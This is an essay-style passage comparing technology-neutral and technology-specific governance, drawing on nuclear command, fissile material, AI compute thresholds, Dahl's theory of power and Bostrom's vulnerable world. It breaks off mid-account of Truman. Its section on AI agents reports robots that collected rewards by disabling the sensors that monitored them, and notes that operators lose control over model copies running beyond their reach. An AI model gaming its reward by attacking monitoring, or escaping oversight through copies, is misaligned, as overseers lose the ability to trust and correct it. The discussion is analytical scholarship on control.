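# Technology-neutral and technology-specific approaches to governing powerful technologies

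## What technology-neutral and technology-specific governance mean

Technology-neutral and technology-specific governance are two approaches to controlling technologies that can do great harm or give great power to whoever holds them. A technology-neutral rule names an outcome, purpose or activity and applies whatever technology people use. The law against murder, for example, covers killing by poison, knife or drone. A technology-specific rule names a technology, component, technique or technical quantity. Examples include a cap on missile launchers and a licence requirement for exporting one class of computer chip. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, between rules on activities and consequences and rules on technical implementations. Reed (2007) observed in *Taking Sides on Technology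 Neutrality* that lawyers also use "technology neutrality" in several different senses.

Most laws fall somewhere between fully technology-neutral and fully technology-specific. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard give the example of a town that could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt other people in a park. Each ban covers more cases than the one before and leaves more to argue about. But naming a technology doesn't necessarily make a rule more precise. A ban on night-time noise above 50 decibels is exact without naming any machine, while a rule that people with leaf blowers must "exercise courtesy" is vague.

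A rule can also be neutral in its wording but still assume a particular technology. Laws that require truck drivers to stop for rest mention no particular kind of truck, but as Crootof and Ard point out, they presume a human driver, and a driverless truck does not need rest.

### Explaining control and writing rules

People arguing about general terms tend to confuse two questions: whether a theory can explain who controls whom without using the technical facts, and whether a rule should name a technology.

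The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a well-known answer to the explanatory question in his essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). He argued that some technologies are merely compatible with a certain arrangement of power, as when advocates of solar energy think it suits a decentralised, democratic society but do not claim that it requires one. Other technologies, he argued, require a certain arrangement as a practical necessity. His clearest example was the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any regime must control it through a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command.

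Winner's argument supports the technical facts less than it seems to, because it depends entirely on the bomb's lethality. Lethality is a technology attribute, a property that many technologies have to different degrees. Anything else as lethal ought to need the same chain of command, so a theory based on attributes could reach that conclusion without referring to the bomb. Winner also asserts that the chain of command is necessary more than he demonstrates it, and he thinks the reasons should be clear to anyone.

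How to explain the control of a technology and how to draft a law about it are separate questions. Even if a general theory of control fully explained nuclear command, legislators could still have good reason to write "plutonium" into the law, because inspectors can weigh plutonium, unlike control. And even if Winner is right that the bomb's physics determine who must command it, a law against unauthorised mass killing would cover the bomb without naming it.

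*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) recommended that legislation be as general about technology as durability and legal certainty allow. Wang and colleagues are stricter, accepting technical criteria only where a neutral rule is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They think nuclear safety meets these conditions because contamination is irreversible, so a law that applies only after harm occurs would come too late.

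Their cautionary case is European legislation on genetically modified organisms, which targets plants that breeders have altered with recombinant DNA technology, a way of splicing genes. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, and developed plants with commercially useful traits that fell outside the legal definition. The risks of mutagenesis may be at least as large as those of recombinant DNA technology.

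Crootof and Ard argue that a technology-specific rule keeps the power to decide with the lawmaker, while a technology-neutral one passes it to whoever interprets the rule. Those interpreters include the regulated companies as well as judges and prosecutors.

### One rule at four levels

The degrees of neutrality are easiest to see when the same worry, that one person could kill a great many people, is stated in four ways.

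- Aim: no one person may cause mass death alone.
- Relation: two people must consent before anyone acts.
- Attribute: two people must consent before anyone uses a system that is fast and irreversible.
- Device: every nuclear warhead must carry a coded lock.

The aim has the widest reach, covering a warhead, an engineered virus and a weapon not yet invented. People who disagree about details can still support it. Crootof and Ard give the example of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, a phrase that states may agree on despite very different views of what it requires.

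The drawback is that nobody can be sure what complies with the aim. For example, the US President needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress. The President cannot physically cause mass death alone, since other people must transmit the order and carry it out. But in the sense that seems to matter, the President more or less can, because doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and changes than to a refusal. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, separates authority, which is legal or political, from ability, which is physical. The aim as worded doesn't specify which of them it limits. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a doctrine document, avoids this difficulty with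 a narrower aim, which is to prevent deliberate arming or launch except on emergency war orders or at the direction of "competent authority". A President acting alone therefore does not breach it.

A rule that specifies a relation between people solves part of the problem, because anyone can check whether two people are present. The Air Force's two-person concept requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times, and the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* gives the purpose as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. Neither wording depends on how a warhead works, and a bank could use the same rule for its vault. Requiring presence is weaker than requiring consent, but it is the closest practical equivalent. However, the Air Force also requires each person to know the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly.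 Two people who cannot read the console would comply only on paper, so the rule still depends on the second person's technical training. It also assumes that the act happens in a particular place where two people can be present.

Adding an attribute confines the rule to cases where a second person is worth the trouble, and the rule covers new technologies without a new law. But its boundary is less clear, because someone has to decide how fast counts as fast. The rule doesn't cover an engineered pandemic, which is irreversible but slow. It does cover opening a dam's floodgates, which is quick and, for the people downstream, irreversible, whether or not the rule's drafters intended that.

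Speed is hard to define as a property even of nuclear weapons. Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the President would have less than ten minutes to decide. That deadline comes from the missiles' flight time and from the fear of losing weapons or the command system before a reply. If bombers were already in the air, or submarines would survive the attack, the President could wait, even if the warheads were identical.

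A rule that names the device is the clearest of the four. The lock, which the Air Force calls a permissive action link, blocks arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code, and an inspector can check whether a warhead has one. The rule covers only warheads, and it doesn't stop a person who already holds the code. One advantage of specific rules, which Crootof and Ard take from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, is that they effectively lapse when the technology moves on, so a bad one does less lasting damage.

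### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes the choice of level harder. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life society could still control it, but nobody knows enough about the harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that by the time the effects are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects become evident only as people deploy a technology and scale it up. By then people have invested in it and grown used to it. Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options open and preferring those whose mistakes are easy to correct. Some critics think he separated technology from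 society too sharply. Crootof and Ard argue that when lawmakers lack information, a neutral rule can block the obvious harms while evidence comes in, but also that a specific rule may be better because it will not last. The choice probably depends on whether a mistaken rule or a missing one would do more damage.

### Nuclear material and nuclear command

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, describes how they are produced. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope weapon-makers want. Enrichment, typically in gas centrifuges, raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium usually has more than 90 per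 cent. Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has historically counted uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as directly usable in weapons. In theory, uranium enriched above 10 per cent could make a practical weapon. The threshold is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger, even in a field where specialists understand the physics well.

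Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Any state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce weapon material. In *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that the world stock of such material was about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025, made up of 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them.

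However, "available" is partly a legal category that excludes material a state produced outside its weapons programme or has promised not to use in weapons. Russia's stock included 25 tonnes of weapon-origin plutonium covered by such a promise under an agreement with the United States. Russia formally ended its participation in that agreement in October 2025, which did not physically change the plutonium.

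Making a nuclear weapon and commanding one are different problems. Making one requires fissile material and the plants to produce it, while commanding one requires recognised authority and working communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems that support the US President's authority to use nuclear weapons. An inspector who accounts for every gram of plutonium does not learn who may order a launch, and even a flawless command system does not stop another country from enriching uranium.

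### Chips, training and model weights

Chips are the main physical input to AI. Developers train a large AI model by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips at once. Training compute is the total number of those operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Some rules use 10^26 operations as a threshold. A training run of that size would keep 10,000 chips busy at full speed for about 116 days if each chip performed 10^15 operations a second (a round figure for illustration).

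Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and produces a file containing them. Large models have billions of weights. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the product of the whole training run without repeating it, though they still need chips to run the model. Other people can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further for a new purpose, and Wang and colleagues note that they can do this without knowing how the developer built it. Models cross borders easily, especially open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Unlike stealing uranium, copying a model leaves the owner with the original.

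"Dual-use" also understates the range of things these models do. A general-purpose technology is one that people use widely across the economy, such as electricity or computing, and large AI models largely fit that description. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with code. Wang and colleagues conclude that because these uses have so little in common, a rule aimed at the model itself can target little besides technical properties such as compute and size, which are often poor proxies for the harms. It seems that rules about a technology tend to become more technical as the technology becomes more general.

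### The evidence and the test

Several kinds of evidence help show how broadly general terms apply. Conceptual analysis can show whether power and control can be defined without naming a device, but not whether the definition works in practice. The history of nuclear command records what states did when the stakes were extremely high, and a comparison of 24 weapon technologies can be used to check whether general attributes are associated with successful agreements. Studies of legislation and treaties track both technology-neutral and technology-specific rules after they are drafted. For AI, the evidence consists of the comparison between chips and nuclear material and the still short record of rules based on training compute.

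The test for all of these is whether the general account leads to correct predictions or rules before anyone adds the technical facts. A fair test requires writing down the general answer first. For the two-person rule, that answer is that requiring a second person prevents anyone from acting alone. This holds up well for a warhead in a guarded bunker, but it fails for a file of model weights once somebody makes a copy that the second person does not know about.

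## Defining power and control without naming a technology

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B otherwise wouldn't. This definition doesn't mention any technology, and Dahl's examples were senators, students and traffic police. He used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, so his definition is a reasonable starting point for the control relation, in which one party can reliably determine what another party, or a device, does or does not do.

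### Dahl's measure of power

Having power over people means changing what they would otherwise have done. A man on a street corner who commands all the drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they do so, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn left at a junction where it usually goes straight does have power.

Dahl thought that "A has power over B" told a reader very little by itself, and he wanted four more facts. The base of A's power is the stock of resources A can draw on, such as a President's veto or control of appointments. The means is what A does with them, for instance threatening to use the veto. The scope is the range of things B does in response, such as passing a bill. The amount is a difference between two probabilities, which Dahl labelled M:

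M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the President appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance without the appeal, then M, the difference between the two, is 0.3. Dahl also imagined a student who has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor asks him politely to read it, the chance stays the same, so M is zero. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 0.99, and M is 0.98. M differs between these two cases only because the professor used a different means.

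M can be negative, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son goes swimming instead. At the other extreme, an M of exactly 1 over a nuclear weapon would mean that the weapon always works when properly ordered and never works otherwise. Meeting this demand is known as the always/never problem.

M measures how much depends on the director, not how safe things are. If a laboratory's staff would never open the dangerous cupboard anyway, the director's order not to open it has no effect and M is zero, even though the cupboard is secure.

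Dahl acknowledged that amounts of power are hard to compare. He could get ten students to turn up for a Friday exam with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no valid way to combine the scope, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale, so the question of who had more power had no answer. The same difficulty applies to any claim that an export office has "more control" than a nuclear inspectorate.

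Power was even harder to measure. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence over Senate decisions between 1946 and 1954. To apply the definition, they needed to know what each senator did before a vote, but nobody had kept such records, so they used the votes themselves as a proxy. Votes could not distinguish senators who led the majority from those who followed it. Dahl saw that a "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it, would rank at the top without influencing anyone.

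He ended the paper with an imaginary argument between a theorist and a sceptic who wants to drop the concept and keep only the measurements. The theorist replies that the definition at least shows what is wrong with each measurement. This defence is fair but modest. The definition is coherent and applies to almost anything, but it predicts nothing because it does not specify what makes B comply.

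### Obedience and locks

Dahl limited power to relations between people, mostly because he thought those would give theorists enough to study. His calculation also works for objects. For example, B, the party subject to power, can be a door, and x, what B does, can be "stays shut".

In an example with invented numbers, two facilities store dangerous material during a week of unrest. At the first, the director orders the staff to keep the door shut and they obey her. At the second, the staff ignore orders, but the door has a coded lock and only the director knows the code. In both places the door has a 0.99 chance of staying shut if the director acts and a 0.40 chance if she doesn't, so M is 0.59 in both, but the two scores differ once conditions change.

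| What happens | Store that relies on obedience | Store that relies on a lock |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week of unrest | 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59 | 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59 |
| The staff turn against the director | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| The code leaks | 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59 | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 |

If the staff mutiny, the orders become useless. The lock's score rises, because more people try the door and the lock stops most of them. A leaked code makes the lock useless but leaves the obedient staff as reliable as before.

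Dahl's terms can describe the difference, because the base of power is authority in one store and sole possession of a code in the other. The amount of power, M, does not show this difference. Someone deciding which store will be safer next year needs to know how loyal the staff are, as well as technical facts such as how codes leak and how long the door would resist a cutting torch. M describes control under present conditions, and the technical facts matter when someone asks how long those conditions will last.

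### Power as a set of tasks

Dahl's definition doesn't specify what A must do to have power. In *The Machinery of Power*, an unpublished paper, Shevlane and Dafoe (2021) accept the definition and list the tasks involved. They describe four kinds of intervention. A restriction makes an action impossible or very difficult, an incentive attaches a reward or punishment to it, an instruction tells B what to do, and persuasion gets B to do it voluntarily. Each one requires A to collect data about B, process it to decide what to do, and carry out the decision.

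A speed camera goes through all of this. It collects data by bouncing radio waves off a car, then processes the data by calculating the car's speed and comparing it with the limit. If the car is too fast, the camera photographs it, and software reads the number plate and looks up the owner. These steps take a second or two. The decision is then implemented by posting the owner a fine.

Gatekeepers in medieval European cities did the same kind of work by hand. They asked each traveller a standard list of questions, checked the answers against the rules on who could enter, and either let the traveller in or turned them away. At an airport, machines do some of this. The same description fits both cases, which is good evidence that a theory of power doesn't need to name devices.

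In this theory, technology matters because it changes how much time and work the tasks take and how much they can cover. US officials needed seven years to tabulate the 1880 census. For the 1890 census, they used machines that sorted and counted punched cards, and finished in two years even though the census was more complicated. In 1911, such machines let British officials ask for the first time how many children had been born in each household and compare the answers with the fathers' occupations. They wanted the results for future eugenics policies. The task was still sorting and counting, but the state could now ask questions whose answers it previously couldn't process.

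Shevlane and Dafoe think such improvements can give A power over more people, power over more kinds of behaviour, or a higher rate of success. These are the same three quantities that Dahl could not combine into one scale.

The theory includes technology as a factor but doesn't specify what any particular technology does. Someone who held it in 1885 could have used it to predict that faster counting would extend the state's reach, but not that the count would take two years instead of seven. Sometimes the technology also determines which interventions are possible. The telegraph greatly increased governments' power to instruct diplomats and naval captains abroad, who had previously acted largely on their own. One American admiral complained of having become an "errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". But a telegraph line cannot block particular messages, while Facebook Messenger can block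 prohibited links. Recognizing this difference requires some knowledge of the equipment.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "general-purpose power technology" for a technology that changes how people exercise power across many settings. Their examples include writing, cameras, walls, doors and locks. They argue that AI is another example because much of exercising power consists of processing information. AI systems can interpret speech and images as well as numbers, identify people, judge behaviour against loosely defined standards such as politeness, and predict how someone will respond to a message.

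They also admit several limits. Carrying out the tasks is necessary for power but rarely enough, since A also needs what they call background resources, such as money, reputation or legal authority. For example, owning a speed camera doesn't let someone fine drivers if they have no right to issue fines. Their list of interventions is incomplete, with omissions including recommendation systems and selective disclosure. The account also neglects ideology and structural power, the advantage people have because of their position in society, for example their gender.

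They infer that wider access to AI will not necessarily spread power more widely, because states and large firms already hold most of the background resources. This prediction could turn out to be wrong. It probably holds for fines and wages, which depend mostly on those resources, but it seems less secure for persuasion, where a stranger with a good message may need very little else.

### Principals, agents and punishment

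Neither account so far explains why B obeys. Principal–agent theory, from economics, offers a reason. A principal delegates work to an agent who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly, 2024) compares this to hiring an electrician. The homeowner pays for skill without being sure of getting it, and can't easily judge the wiring afterwards. The principal can respond by monitoring the agent and by offering rewards or imposing punishments.

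If an agent gains 10 by cutting corners, would lose 40 from being punished, and cares only about these payoffs, it will cut corners unless the chance of punishment is above one in four. The principal can monitor less if the punishment is harsher, but must monitor more if the agent has more to gain from cutting corners.

In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) treats civilian leaders as the principal and the armed forces as the agent to explain how civilians control people who have all the weapons. In his account, military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. He calls doing what the civilians want "working" and failing to do it "shirking". Ashbrook's *Civilian Rumsfeld* adds that the more monitoring costs, the less intrusive it is likely to be. It also explains that Feaver was trying to replace Samuel Huntington's theory that the United States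 prevailed in the Cold War because civilians had adopted a particular method of control. By many of Huntington's own indicators, they never adopted it.

Technology affects the chance of getting caught. Satellites and video links that let a President watch an operation live should make shirking riskier and officers more obedient, but they also seem to have moved disagreement to an earlier stage. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argue in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that as officers see their autonomy disappearing, they bargain tacitly over how many resources the President will commit to a crisis. They found support for this by comparing limited uses of force from different technological eras. The one-line calculation above does not account for this bargaining.

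Harnly also tested the prediction, shared by most writers on civil–military relations, that an agent with two disagreeing principals gains freedom by playing them off against each other. The US armed forces answer to both the President and Congress. Between 2013 and 2016, the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10, an attack aircraft. The Obama administration agreed, but Congress refused, and the Air Force had to keep the plane. Between 2017 and 2019, the Air Force wanted to keep space operations. The President wanted a separate Space Force, and Congress resisted for two years before giving in, so the Air Force lost again. From these cases and a third, the repeal of the ban on women flying in combat, Harnly concluded that divided principals do not reliably give the agent more autonomy. In one instance, the Air Force preferred less autonomy.

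Three cases from one service are weak grounds for overturning the theory, but they show that its prediction does not always hold. The prediction failed for political reasons, such as which principal had the authority to decide and which parts of the country stood to lose, and not because of anything about aircraft or satellites. *Principled Agents* (2017) addresses a different gap in the theory by adding the culture of each armed service, presumably because an army and a navy may behave differently even under identical monitoring.

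Conceptual analysis can show that it makes sense to understand control in terms of information, monitoring and punishment. Researchers have to look at cases, as Harnly did, to learn whether officers behave as the theory expects.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to derive whole institutions from a technology's effects, without naming the technology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

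Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

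He then sorts possible black balls by their effects:

- "Easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals can cause it. In his example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.
- "Safe first strike": a few powerful states have strong reasons to attack first.
- "Worse global warming": a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating.
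- "Surprising strangelets": people go ahead with a technology in good faith, and it turns out to have a hidden, catastrophic flaw.

Bostrom arrives at the institutions he proposes by eliminating alternatives. In principle, the world could stop developing technology, change people's motives, police individuals extremely well, or govern states extremely well. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks it would itself be a catastrophe.

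Changing people's motives would do surprisingly little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering five orders of magnitude (from one person to 100,000, say), halving the residual moves it by 0.3 of an order, or 6 per cent of the scale.

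The remaining options are policing and global governance. States must stop individuals who can't be deterred before they act, which requires the ability to watch everyone and intervene in time. When states gain from attacking first, some authority above them must be able to forbid it. Bostrom argues that the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers respond. He acknowledges the danger of totalitarianism and doesn't claim to have shown that such a system would be desirable overall.

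Policing a technology requires technical facts about it, although the argument so far seems to use none. Bostrom writes that the feasibility of surveillance depends on "the specifics of the scenario". He asks how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the steps are, and whether observers can distinguish them from behaviour that should stay legal. The last question is close to what arms-control scholars call distinguishability.

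The first of these depends on timing. Police can stop an attack only if preparing it takes longer than noticing it and getting there. They would have plenty of time to stop five people working for a year on a bulky device, but might not have time to stop someone who needs one afternoon at a kitchen sink, another of Bostrom's examples, even though the two weapons could be equally destructive. The tags also assume that a person carries out the dangerous act where a camera on that person can see it, so they wouldn't detect a program running by itself in a data centre.

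In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) first thought that the existence of simple recipes for catastrophe depended only on the laws of physics and a civilisation's existing technology. He later concluded that contingent facts matter too. For example, whether a new molecule starts a pandemic depends partly on how well the immune systems of the time can make antibodies against it. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, where one hot spark and a little oxygen could start a fire that burned across the surface. The same spark would be harmless on Earth. A technology's effects therefore depend on its surroundings, so a theory that starts from those effects already relies on assumptions about the surroundings.

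Technical facts also help identify where a less restrictive safeguard would work. Much of the difficulty of making nuclear weapons lies in producing the fissile material. The energy itself is inexpensive, since Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to one kiloton of explosive energy would cost around $50,000. Because fissile material is rare and hard to make, inspectors can guard it without restricting everyone else. Bostrom recommends similar partial measures for biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for laboratories so that they don't buy their own machines.

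His general solution is extreme because it has to work against technologies that nobody can describe yet. If people don't know which material to guard, they have to watch everything. Reasoning from effects alone leads to an institution, but one far more intrusive than most particular technologies would require.

### What makes the bomb need a hierarchy

The best-known objection to theories that define power and control without naming a technology is Langdon Winner's claim that the atomic bomb requires a hierarchy. The obvious reply is that anything equally lethal would require one too.

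Bostrom's thought experiment shows that this reply overlooks scarcity. A nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery would be as lethal as a real one, but no chain of command could contain it, because everybody would have the parts at home. Governments would have to watch the whole population or give up on control. A theorist who knew only that the bomb was lethal would wrongly predict that a hierarchy could control it. Hierarchy works for real nuclear weapons because they are also scarce, since enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult to produce.

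Adding scarcity to the list of attributes repairs the general theory without naming the bomb, but it means conceding a good deal to Winner. People know that scarcity matters because they know how bombs are made, so someone who starts with an unfamiliar technology can't be sure that the list is complete. Whether nuclear states actually built the hierarchy that Winner thought unavoidable is a historical question.

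Winner's 1980 essay also used a weaker example, the low overpasses on the roads from New York City to the Long Island beaches. According to Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, Moses had them built low to keep out buses and the poor and black passengers who rode them. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what it means for humans to control machines, notes that the story has since been discredited, although Moses's prejudices are not in doubt. Winner's argument about the bomb still holds because it never depended on anyone's motives. An overpass that is too low for a bus also stops the bus whatever the engineer intended. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* reports Winner's later complaint that scholars spent too much time on who designed a technology and too little on its material consequences.

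### Power that nobody exercises

Dahl noted that his measure, M, does not depend on what A intends, so it fits the overpass well enough. But building the overpass was an action, and critics of Dahl have argued that some power involves no action at all.

Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, argued in 1974 that A can have power over B by shaping what B wants. The formula can still represent this kind of power. If a campaign raises the chance that B will support a war from 0.2 to 0.7, then M, the change in probability, is 0.5, even if B now sincerely believes in the war. But it is hard to find out what B would have wanted otherwise, because B is the obvious person to ask and may no longer know. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz wrote about power over the agenda, which keeps some questions from reaching a vote. A committee chair who leaves an item off the agenda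 has still acted, and the effect of that act can in principle be measured as M.

Structural power is harder to define. In a town with one large employer, the council might never propose a local tax because it expects the company would leave in response. The company has made no threat and may not know that anyone considered the tax. With no act to put into the formula, the company appears to have no power, which most people in the town would find absurd.

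The formula still works if we replace "A acts" with "the company is in town". The council would probably have raised the tax if the company had never come, so M is large again. But a river that floods every spring also changes what the council does, so by this definition the river has power over the town. Dahl deliberately avoided the question of how power relates to causation, and that becomes a problem when the formula is applied to structural power. Shevlane and Dafoe leave a similar gap. They mention the "platform power" that technology companies hold because so many people use their services, but they treat it as a background resource and don't explain it. A regulator who used their list to look for misuse of power would find what a company did but overlook the power it holds through its position.

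### When the thing under control acts on its own

AI agents are programs that choose their own steps towards a goal. In some ways they resemble both a soldier, who can disobey, and a lock, which can break. Shevlane and Dafoe count software as more of an agent the more it chooses flexibly among many possible moves, plans ahead, and changes its approach based on what works.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about such machines in the middle of the twentieth century. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* presents his argument as a game with three conditions: the legal moves are knowable, a clear criterion scores them as better or worse, and the machine can adjust its play to score higher. Such a machine can learn to beat its designer, even though all its abilities derive from the designer. The relation between maker and machine can therefore change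 after the machine is built, and an M measured at the start may later be wrong.

The same essay describes something like shirking, citing the many stories of robots that learned to collect a reward for finishing a job by disabling the sensors that would have detected more work to do. In Feaver's terms, the agent has attacked the monitoring. A soldier might do the same out of fear of punishment or dislike of the work, whereas the robot does it simply because it was built to raise its score.

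The essay is sceptical of the usual conclusion of this reasoning. If people assume an opponent that has an unknowable mind, adapts without limit and can escape from any container, they have already assumed that nobody can control it. This is a good objection to a style of argument, but it isn't evidence that any particular agent is under control.

Dahl's measure still works when B is a program. In one respect it works better than it does for senators, because an operator can reset the program and run it a thousand times with an instruction and a thousand times without. Counting obedience alone is not enough, because a program that always follows instructions might have done the same things without them, like drivers who would keep to the right whether or not a bystander told them to. Control shows only when an instruction conflicts with what the program would otherwise do, and operators may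 be least willing to test those cases outside a laboratory.

Control can also reverse without anyone noticing. Dahl described a company whose president announces policies that the top officials carry out at once. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had suggested every one of them beforehand. A manager who approves whatever plan an AI agent proposes is in the president's position, even though the agent has broken no rule and the manager has signed off on everything.

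Principal–agent theory is harder to apply to a program, because it depends on the agent minding punishment. A developer can switch a program off, restrict what it can reach, or retrain it. Retraining changes the program's tendencies rather than giving it a reason to restrain them, as the fear of a court martial does for a soldier. It is closer to Lukes's shaping of wants than to anything in Feaver, and in both cases an outsider can't easily tell whether the shaping has worked.

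Dahl also set a condition that he thought almost too obvious to state, that A has no power over B unless there is some connection between them. This connection is hard for a senator or a soldier to lose, but the operator of a program loses it with any copy that runs where they can't reach it, however much power (M) they had over that copy before.

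## Nuclear command structures as historical cases

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and each has faced what Peter Feaver called the always/never problem of making sure that the weapons always launch when properly ordered and never otherwise. These states had much the same weapon but different governments, enemies and equipment, so comparing them is a fairly good way to test how much a general theory of control can explain without the technical facts.

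### Two error rates

The "always" error is the probability that the weapons don't launch when someone with authority orders it. The "never" error is the probability that they launch or explode without such an order. Dahl's measure of power, M, is 1 minus the sum of the two errors. An arsenal that fails to launch on one order in a hundred scores 0.99. An arsenal that always launches when ordered but has a one in a hundred chance of launching without an order gets the same score, though hardly anyone would call the two equally well controlled.

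An order to launch may never come, but every weapon can produce a "never" error on any day of the year. Suppose, to use an invented number, that each weapon has a one in a million chance per year of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The United States has nearly 4,000 nuclear weapons, according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists. If the weapons fail independently, the chance of at least one such launch from 4,000 weapons over 50 years is:

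1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(4,000 × 50) ≈ 0.18

The combined risk is 18 per cent, although the risk for any single weapon sounds negligible. For a state with 50 weapons, the combined risk is 0.25 per cent.

The result changes if the weapons share a cause of failure. If each weapon's one-in-a-million annual risk came entirely from events that affect every weapon at once, such as a false order that all the crews believe, the large arsenal's 50-year chance of an accident would fall to 0.005 per cent, but an accident would launch all 4,000 weapons. The expected number of launches is 0.2 whether the failures are independent or shared.

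A more likely problem is a shared cause that engineers miss because they test weapons one at a time. If such an event has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the 50-year risk rises from 18 to 22 per cent for the large arsenal and from 0.25 to about 5 per cent for the small one, so having few weapons gives less protection than it seems to.

In *Beyond the Rubicon*, a dissertation on nuclear command outside the superpowers, Arceneaux (2019) writes that any effort to make an arsenal more reliable weakens the safeguards against unwanted use, and that strengthening those safeguards makes the arsenal less reliable. This is usually right, because each extra approval adds a step at which a genuine order can fail. If an order must pass five steps that each work 99 per cent of the time, it gets through about 95 per cent of the time.

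Knight-Boyle describes how US land-based missiles launch by a vote. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch. Suppose each crew would fail to carry out a genuine order one time in ten and would act without an order one time in a thousand. With the vote, the chance of failing to launch when ordered (the "always" error) falls to about 1 in 2,200, and the chance of launching without an order (the "never" error) falls to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the crews make their mistakes independently, which they would not if a false order with valid codes reached all five.

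### Custody, locks and the President

In 1945 US President Harry Truman had less control over the bomb than people tend to assume. The Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved the order to bomb Japan. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "noninterference". On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Chief of Staff wrote that nobody was to drop a third bomb on Japan without the President's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

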